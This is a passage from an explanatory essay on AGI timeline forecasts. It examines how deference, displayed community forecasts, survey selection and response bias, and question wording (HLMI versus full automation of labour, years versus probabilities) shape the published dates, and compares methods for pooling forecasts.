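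These economists find out within about a year how accurate they were. No one has yet been scored on the arrival of AGI, so observers have to judge timeline forecasters mostly by their track records on other questions, the quality of their reasoning, and whether they agree with people the observers already respect. Timeline forecasters should therefore feel more pressure to agree than economists do. They should also have less incentive to try to win a contest, because nobody can declare a winner, although an unusually early date can still attract attention.

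*AI 2027* shows how an early date can become prominent without anyone exaggerating. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when writing began and had moved to 2028 by publication. Lifland's was 2031. One author explained that changing the year would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft, and that all of them considered 2027 plausible. This author said that how well the story would spread was not an explicit consideration, but did give some weight to telling people that dramatic change could come very soon. Readers who took the title as a forecast and deferred to it adopted an earlier date than either Kokotajlo's or Lifland's.

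No direct evidence shows that reputation affected the forecasts in Epoch AI's table, and the table gives some reason to doubt that it mattered much. Public reputation matters most for Cotra, Karnofsky and Samotsvety, who put their names to their forecasts, but the earliest date came from Metaculus, where many users forecast under pseudonyms. Those users still compete for scores and rankings, but they evidently didn't need a public reputation in the field to forecast an early date.

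### Experiments on seeing other people's estimates

Laboratory experiments can separate social influence from shared evidence because the experimenters decide what people see. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which 144 people answered factual questions and could revise their answers over five rounds. Depending on the condition, they saw the average of the others' answers, all of the others' answers, or nothing.

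When participants saw other people's answers, the spread of answers narrowed, but the group's collective estimate did not become more accurate. The truth also tended to end up near the edge of the group's range or outside it. For example, if forecasts spanning 2030 to 2080 narrow to 2040 to 2060, the range no longer includes a true date of 2070. Participants also became more confident, which made the group look more reliable even though its range had become less reliable. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that if the crowd starts with a bias, social influence concentrates the answers around the biased value.

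Individuals can still benefit from moving towards the group, even if the group's average stays the same, because those with poor first guesses have a lot to gain. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed proportions and then saw each other's guesses. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8 on a scale of 0 to 100.

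Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that communication made a group's average estimate more accurate in decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts. It tended to make the average less accurate in centralised networks, where one person was connected to everyone else. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, and were randomly assigned to one of these networks or to a control group without contact.

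The group's average improves because more accurate people tend to revise their estimates less. Suppose a meal has 1,000 calories, one person guesses 1,000 and another 600, and both see the average of 800. If the accurate person moves a quarter of the way towards it, to 950, and the other moves halfway, to 700, the new average is 825. In a centralised network, everyone moves towards the estimate of the person at the centre, so the result depends on whether that person is right.

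Deference improves AI timeline forecasts only if the forecasters who stand firm are also the more accurate ones. People who know about food can often tell that they do, and have had their guesses corrected before, but nobody has had that kind of feedback about AGI. If the most stubborn forecasters are just the ones with the strongest opinions, the average will move towards them whether or not they are right.

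Some later work suggests that a centralised network isn't always worse. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the data from both of the studies above. They write the group's estimate as

group estimate = ω × central person's estimate + (1 − ω) × average of everyone's first estimates

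where ω runs from 0, if everyone has equal influence, to 1, if one person decides. When the first estimates formed a roughly normal curve, groups did better with decentralised influence. When a few estimates were extremely high, centralised influence did better, because giving extra weight to one person reduces the effect of wild guesses on the average. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) likewise argues that communication has no single effect, good or bad, and that this explains why earlier studies contradicted each other.

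The formula also shows how much information a group loses by relying on one person. If errors are independent and equal in size, and ω is one third, fifty forecasters provide about as much information as eight who don't defer. Adding more forecasters could not raise that figure above nine.

Dates for AGI have a long tail because a few forecasters expect it to take centuries. Surveys and forecasting platforms usually report medians, which these extreme answers barely affect. Medians therefore already provide most of the protection against extreme answers that the influence of a central figure like Cotra would provide, and they depend less on one person's errors.

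### Displaying a community forecast

Metaculus shows its users a pooled forecast, the Community Prediction, which resembles the condition in which Lorenz and colleagues showed people the average. No single user dominates it, a feature it shares with Becker and colleagues' decentralised networks, so the experiments don't suggest that displaying it must push the AGI date in a particular direction. They do suggest that displaying it brings users' forecasts closer together, so close agreement among users is weak evidence that the date is right.

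Metaculus' *FAQ* says that the pooled forecast, called the Community Prediction, is often better than any individual's because people's differing information and biases balance out, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". Displaying this forecast makes users' answers less independent and gives them an easy way to score well. Metaculus has acknowledged that someone who always copied the Community Prediction would do well on one of its accuracy measures. The title *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* describes the general problem, which is that copying can benefit the individual while harming the group.

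Metaculus reduces imitation by hiding the Community Prediction for a period after a question opens. It has also considered a ranking that would count only the last forecast each user makes before that period ends. These measures help with new questions, but people have been forecasting on the main AGI questions since 2020. Nearly everyone who has joined since then could see the community's date before giving their own.

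There is limited evidence on how much forecasters copy each other. One analysis of Metaculus forecasts found that people strongly prefer multiples of five and also choose the existing median more often than this preference would explain. But it found little sign of herding overall, and no sign that herding increased as more people forecast. Someone who matches the median may also have reached that number independently from the same evidence.

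Copying the median leaves it where it is but makes it harder to move. Suppose 100 people have forecast when AGI will arrive, and half of them move to earlier dates after some news, which is enough to shift the median. If another 400 people had copied the old median and never updated, the same 50 changes would hardly affect it. A crowd with many inactive copiers would respond to news slowly, and its forecast would drift in one direction for longer than it should. Metaculus limits this by giving recent forecasts more weight.

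*Crowd control* found that people gave more weight to others' estimates the further those estimates were from their own, though some earlier studies found the reverse when the estimates were far apart. If AI forecasters behave the same way, displaying a forecast date would most affect the people with the most unusual views, whose independent estimates are most valuable to a pooled forecast.

Metaculus could measure how much its displayed AGI forecast influences users by hiding it from a random half of new users until they had given their own date. If that half gave a similar median with a wider spread, seeing the forecast would be narrowing the range of answers without shifting the median. A different median would show that the displayed forecast was shifting users' answers overall. Metaculus doesn't appear to have published such an experiment.

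### When deferring makes sense

Most people don't have months to study AI timelines, and someone who has spent that long on them probably has a better estimate. Suppose a typical reader's own date would be off by about 20 years and a specialist's by about 10. If their errors are unrelated, the reader's best estimate gives the specialist's date 80% of the weight and is off by about 9 years. A reader who ignored the specialist in order to think independently would still be off by about 20 years, more than twice as much.

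The cost falls on anyone who later averages the readers' dates, because everyone who deferred shares the specialist's error. The size of this cost depends on how independent the readers were to begin with. The table gives typical errors for 100 readers, all of whom either ignore the specialist or give the specialist's date a weight of 80%:

| Readers' own errors | Do they defer? | Each reader's error | Error of their average |
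|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | 20 years | 2 years |
| Independent | Yes | 9 years | 8 years |
| Correlation of 0.2 | No | 20 years | 9 years |
| Correlation of 0.2 | Yes | 9 years | 8 years |

Deferring makes the average four times less accurate if forecasters' errors are independent, but slightly more accurate if the errors have a correlation of only 0.2. The usual complaint that deference destroys the wisdom of crowds therefore holds only if errors are largely independent, which is unlikely among people who read the same reports and arguments. Deference still creates false confidence, because agreement among 100 people who defer to the same specialist looks like far more evidence than it is.

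A story in the comments on Clarke's post supports both sides. In 2018 the commenter asked more than a dozen people why they expected AI to reach a certain ability very soon, and they said that smart people they trusted had told them so. The commenter traced the claim back through some of those people to Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind. Nearly everyone was repeating his view without knowing his reasons, and he turned out to be right about a year later.

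How well deference works depends on whom people choose to trust. Another commenter warned of "anti-deference", where a group rejects the views of experts it considers outsiders. For example, if nobody in AI safety takes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus seriously, his doubts about current methods might even make people expect AGI sooner. The same commenter thought the community ignored whole fields relevant to timelines, such as intelligence research and the history of technology. Someone who defers only to members of a group that expects AGI early will get an early date, however carefully they choose among those members.

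Forecasters can keep most of the benefit of deference by stating both their independent impression, which leaves out other people's conclusions, and their overall view, which includes them. Other forecasters can then pool the independent impressions, while the overall view is the better guide for the forecaster's own decisions. One forecaster who gives AI a 50% chance of fully automating AI research within five years usually states probabilities closer to the independent view, to avoid starting a cascade of deference. Taking other people's views into account would somewhat widen this forecaster's range and make the median later.

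The two numbers are hard to keep separate. The same forecaster admits that even the independent view comes from talking to many people, and a commenter on Clarke's post found that the two tend to merge over time. Forecasters could avoid some of this by writing down a date before they discuss the question or look up other people's dates, as Metaculus in effect asks its users to do on new questions. Most people who follow the field are probably too late to do this for AGI, because they already know several well-known forecasters' dates.

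## Who is asked and how the question is worded

The explanations so far all assume that something shaped what forecasters believe. But Epoch AI could have found the same pattern even if every forecaster's belief were sound, because it could compare only published forecasts, which answered different questions. Dates from other forecasters, or in answer to differently worded questions, might have been closer to those from the outside-view models.

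### Which forecasts a review includes

Epoch AI included individual forecasters only if their timelines were "both explicit and influential". A review that compares probabilities needs a rule like this, but the rule may favour short timelines, because people who expect advanced AI soon have a reason to publish a date and people who think the question is premature often decline to give one. Convergence Analysis cites the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who have both argued publicly against short timelines without offering their own forecasts, so a table of numerical forecasts leaves them out.

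Zershaaneh Qureshi had this problem when she collected forecasts for that review. In the comments on Convergence Analysis' post, she explains that she listed well-known people in the field and looked for their recent predictions. Many had made none, and the predictions she found leaned heavily towards early dates. She was new to AI safety and suspected that she had first heard of the people who were most worried. To correct for this, she looked for sceptics and added the economist Robin Hanson, who puts human-level AI at least a century away. He was less prominent than some of the others but had given rough numbers.

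Adding Hanson shows that such views exist but not how common they are, which matters a great deal with so few forecasts. Averaging the log-odds of the five judgements in Epoch AI's table, with equal weights, gives 53% for 2050. Adding one more forecaster at 5%, an invented figure for someone with views like Hanson's, would lower this to 41%. It would take four such sceptics to bring the pooled forecast closer to Davidson's model than to Cotra's. But Epoch AI's rule removed forecasts at both ends, since it also excluded Kokotajlo, whose dates were earlier than most of those in the table.

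Selection can also happen earlier, when people choose a career. Someone who thinks AGI is achievable within a working life has more reason to work on it. According to Longterm Wiki, AI Impacts analysed twelve surveys from 1972 to 2016 and listed over-optimism among AGI researchers as a possible source of bias. This fits AI Impacts' corrected data on public predictions, in which AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. The difference doesn't show which group is right, because people who work on AGI may also know more about it.

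Nuño Sempere, one of Samotsvety's forecasters, made a similar point about the debate over AI risk. People who find the arguments convincing tend to stay and develop them further, while those who find them weak mostly move on. The case for concern therefore gets more attention than the case against it, even if each person judges the arguments honestly. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of very capable AI gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. It is hard to tell whether thinking about the subject raised their estimates or whether they thought about it more because they were already worried. Sempere's argument concerns risk, and it applies to timelines only if people who expect AGI early are also more likely to stay in the debate.

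### Who answers a survey

A survey of researchers avoids some of these problems because it also reaches people who would never publish a forecast, but most researchers don't reply. Only 17% of those AI Impacts selected in 2022 did, and Epoch AI warned that the result would be biased if people who forecast early dates were more willing to answer.

Response bias could have raised the survey's figure noticeably, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the survey and the outside-view model. Suppose some researchers give a 60% chance of HLMI by 2050 and the rest give 5%. The survey's figure of 40% then implies that 64% of the answers came from the first group. If that group was twice as likely to reply as the second, the average among all the researchers was about 31%. For that average to be as low as Davidson's 11%, the first group would have to have been about 14 times as likely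 to reply.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports its response rate but no test for response bias. AI Impacts took more care with the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15%. It kept the invitations vague about the subject so that people with strong views on AI's future would have no special reason to open the survey, and it offered $50 for taking part after a pilot showed that payment increased replies. The researchers then looked for signs of response bias and found none that would change the results much. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because they had no dates from the 85% who didn't respond.

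The mix of people invited also affects the forecast date. In the 2023 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Neither time in the field nor number of citations made a significant difference.

### The public and the bond market

The American public, which is far from the people who build timeline models, also gives early dates for AGI. Its median in the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey was only two years away. This is a rough test of whether the models are responsible for early dates, which would seem more likely if only people who know the models gave them.

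These answers are poor evidence about AI. The median forecast was five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence, although superintelligence is by definition more capable, and the median for AGI was earlier than both. Many respondents probably did not clearly understand how the terms differ. But the survey shows that people can predict short timelines without knowing anything about computing costs. An early date from someone in the field is therefore weak evidence that it came from a compute-based model.

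Financial markets seemed to point the other way. In January 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer in the future have little reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. A standard formula in economics puts the two effects together:

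r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption, θ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth of 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 30% a year, it would be 31%. If they expected 2% growth but a 5% risk of extinction every year, ρ would rise by about five points and the interest rate to around 8%. At the time, inflation-protected US government bonds paid less than 2%, even over thirty years.

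On this reading, people with a lot of money at stake were closer to the outside view than to the forecasters in Epoch AI's table. The argument works only if investors had thought about transformative AI, and rates would also be low if hardly any had. An investor who did expect it could bet on rising rates, but might have to wait years for others to agree, and the winnings would matter little if transformative AI was about to make the investor very rich or kill them. Interest rates also average over many possible futures, so one can't infer a median date from them, and a small chance of explosive growth would barely affect them.

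The bond market therefore doesn't refute the early forecasts. But thoughtful groups of people don't all seem to arrive at dates near 2050. The bond market and the superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament suggest later dates, while the American public's answers suggest earlier ones.

### Tasks and occupations

The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. AI Impacts randomly assigns researchers a question about either HLMI or full automation of labour (FAOL). HLMI is about every task, whereas FAOL is reached when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

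A machine that can do every task can do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but researchers put it much later in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023:

| Survey year | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(The 2022 HLMI date is AI Impacts' recalculated one.) The gap doesn't require any individual to be inconsistent, because each person answers only one of the two questions. But random assignment should give the two groups much the same beliefs, so nearly all of the gap must come from the questions.

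*Thousands of AI Authors* offers several possible explanations without settling on one. Only the HLMI question asks people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may have taken "automation" to mean that companies actually replace their workers, despite the instructions, and some may have considered physical work only when they read about occupations. The FAOL question also comes at the end of a series, after respondents have said when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and have named a job they expect to be among the last to be automated.

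The jobs respondents named count somewhat against the explanation about physical work, since the largest group was computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences (77). The series of questions seems a more promising explanation. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work has several obstacles in mind that the words "every task" don't bring up. If so, the FAOL question works a little like the outside view, by drawing attention to difficulties that a general impression leaves out. It could also make people too pessimistic by focusing them on the hardest case.

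### How the choice of question affects the comparison

Epoch AI's table contains only the answer about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). When AI Impacts published the 2022 results, Katja Grace had warned in the announcement that the headline date "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation of labour (FAOL) (reposted in Stein-Perlman, 2022, *2022 AI expert survey results*). AI Impacts hadn't yet analysed those answers, and it expected the headline date to be earlier than an overall estimate from the survey.

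The later analysis shows how much the omission mattered. In the 2022 survey, researchers who answered the FAOL question gave a 10% chance by 2050, almost the same as the 11% in Davidson's model:

| 2022 survey question | Chance by 2050 | Distance from biological anchors | Distance from semi-informative priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 40% | 0.29 | 1.69 |
| FAOL | 10% | 2.08 | 0.11 |

The distances are in log-odds, as before. Answers to the first question support the inside-view model, while answers to the second, from the same survey, support the outside-view model. A reader who knows only the HLMI date will think AI researchers broadly agreed with Cotra's model, but many of them would have given a very different answer to a question with nearly the same meaning.

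The survey's wording has less effect on the pooled judgement in Epoch AI's table. Epoch's staff gave the survey a weight of 0.08, so replacing the survey's 40% with 10% lowers the pooled judgement for 2050 from 57% to about 54%. With equal weights, it falls from 53% to 45%, which is still very close to Cotra's 47%. Wording can therefore explain why the survey seemed to agree with the inside view, but the pooled judgement depends mainly on the forecasts from Metaculus, Samotsvety and Cotra herself.

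Qureshi gives the FAOL answers little weight because she suspects that the word "automation" led respondents to picture machines already in use, whereas forecasts of TAI usually concern when the capability first exists. This is a fair reason to prefer HLMI, though it rests on a guess about what respondents were thinking. AI Impacts could test the guess by asking about HLMI after the same series of occupations. If the HLMI dates moved later, the series rather than the word "automation" would be responsible for the later FAOL dates.

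### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. It asks half of the respondents in how many years the chance of a milestone will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the other half for the chance that the milestone will arrive within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 or 50 years. In the 2023 survey, the first group's answers put HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. The median of Cotra's model is 2052, so the researchers' forecast was earlier than the model's under the first form of the question and later under the second.

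The effect also appeared in the two earlier surveys. *Some survey results!* (2017) reported that in the 2016 survey the median researcher expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, but those who were asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years said 30%. Asking about occupations as well made the difference much larger. For a date twenty years away, the median probability was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for the automation of all occupations.

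The median answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting, show both effects together:

| What respondents had to state | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

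Respondents give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years when asked one form of the question, and within 40 years when asked the other. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

Asking researchers about past progress has given a far later date than any direct question about the future. Between 2012 and 2017, Hanson informally asked around 15 experts how much progress their field had made towards human-level AI. Extrapolating from their answers gives a wait of 372 years, according to Convergence Analysis. With so few people, one or two sceptics could have produced much of that figure, but the method relies on researchers' judgement only about the past, which they know well.

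### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers. He argued that HLMI and FAOL should be treated as two attempts to measure the same thing, and combined them into one forecast. He also took the median of the researchers' probabilities for each year, rather than the mean, as AI Impacts had, and fitted more flexible curves to their answers.

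| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation puts the median date for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the 2116 that AI Impacts published.)

The combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of full automation 26 years later than the headline HLMI forecast does. Its chance by 2050 is only a little over 20%, about the same as the superforecasters' in the Persuasion Tournament and closer to Davidson's model than to Cotra's. However, its 80% date is slightly earlier than for HLMI alone, because using the median shortens the long tail. The title of a forum post about the reanalysis, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, is true of the median date but not of the whole forecast.

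Adamczewski is uncertain about two choices that determine how much to trust the later dates. He has moderate confidence that combining the two questions is an improvement and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. Only the flexible curves clearly fit the data better, and they hardly change the result. AI Impacts welcomed the work in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and, according to Adamczewski, plans to use his code for future surveys.

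His more useful recommendation may be to stop quoting a single year. The middle half of the researchers' probabilities for automation by 2048 ran from 1% to 60%, a range that easily contains both Cotra's and Davidson's figures for 2050. The researchers don't seem to realise how far apart they are. In the 2023 survey, 44% of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

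### Averaging probabilities and averaging odds

When forecasters disagree this much, the formula for pooling their answers also matters. Adamczewski gives the example of two people who put the chance of an event at 1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 5.5%. To average the odds instead, one converts the probabilities to odds of 1:99 and 1:9, multiplies the odds together and takes the square root:

√(1/99 × 1/9) ≈ 0.0335, or a probability of 3.2%

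Now suppose the first person says 0.1% instead of 1%. The ordinary average falls only slightly, to about 5%, but the average based on odds drops to 1%. Averaging odds gives more weight to the difference between 1% and 0.1%, which is right if the person has good reasons for being so sure and wrong if they are overconfident.

Pooling forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds fails when anyone answers 0%, because a single zero makes the pooled odds zero. Adamczewski couldn't use this method on the AI Impacts answers because, for nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are too close to 0% or 100%. He found that the ordinary average of the probabilities gives roughly the same result as averaging odds after raising every probability below 10% to 10% and lowering every one above 90% to 90%. AI Impacts uses the ordinary average, so it in effect ignores how far beyond those limits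 the most confident researchers' probabilities are.

The difference between the formulas is clearest when a group is divided. If six researchers give full automation a 90% chance by 2100 and four give it 1%, the ordinary average is 54%, averaging the odds gives 37%, and the median is 90%. The answers about FAOL by 2100 look somewhat like this, with one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. Epoch AI's five judgements are much closer together, so changing the formula barely affects the result. But one of the five is itself an average of answers from hundreds of researchers who disagree, and AI Impacts chose the formula for that average before Epoch AI added it to the table.
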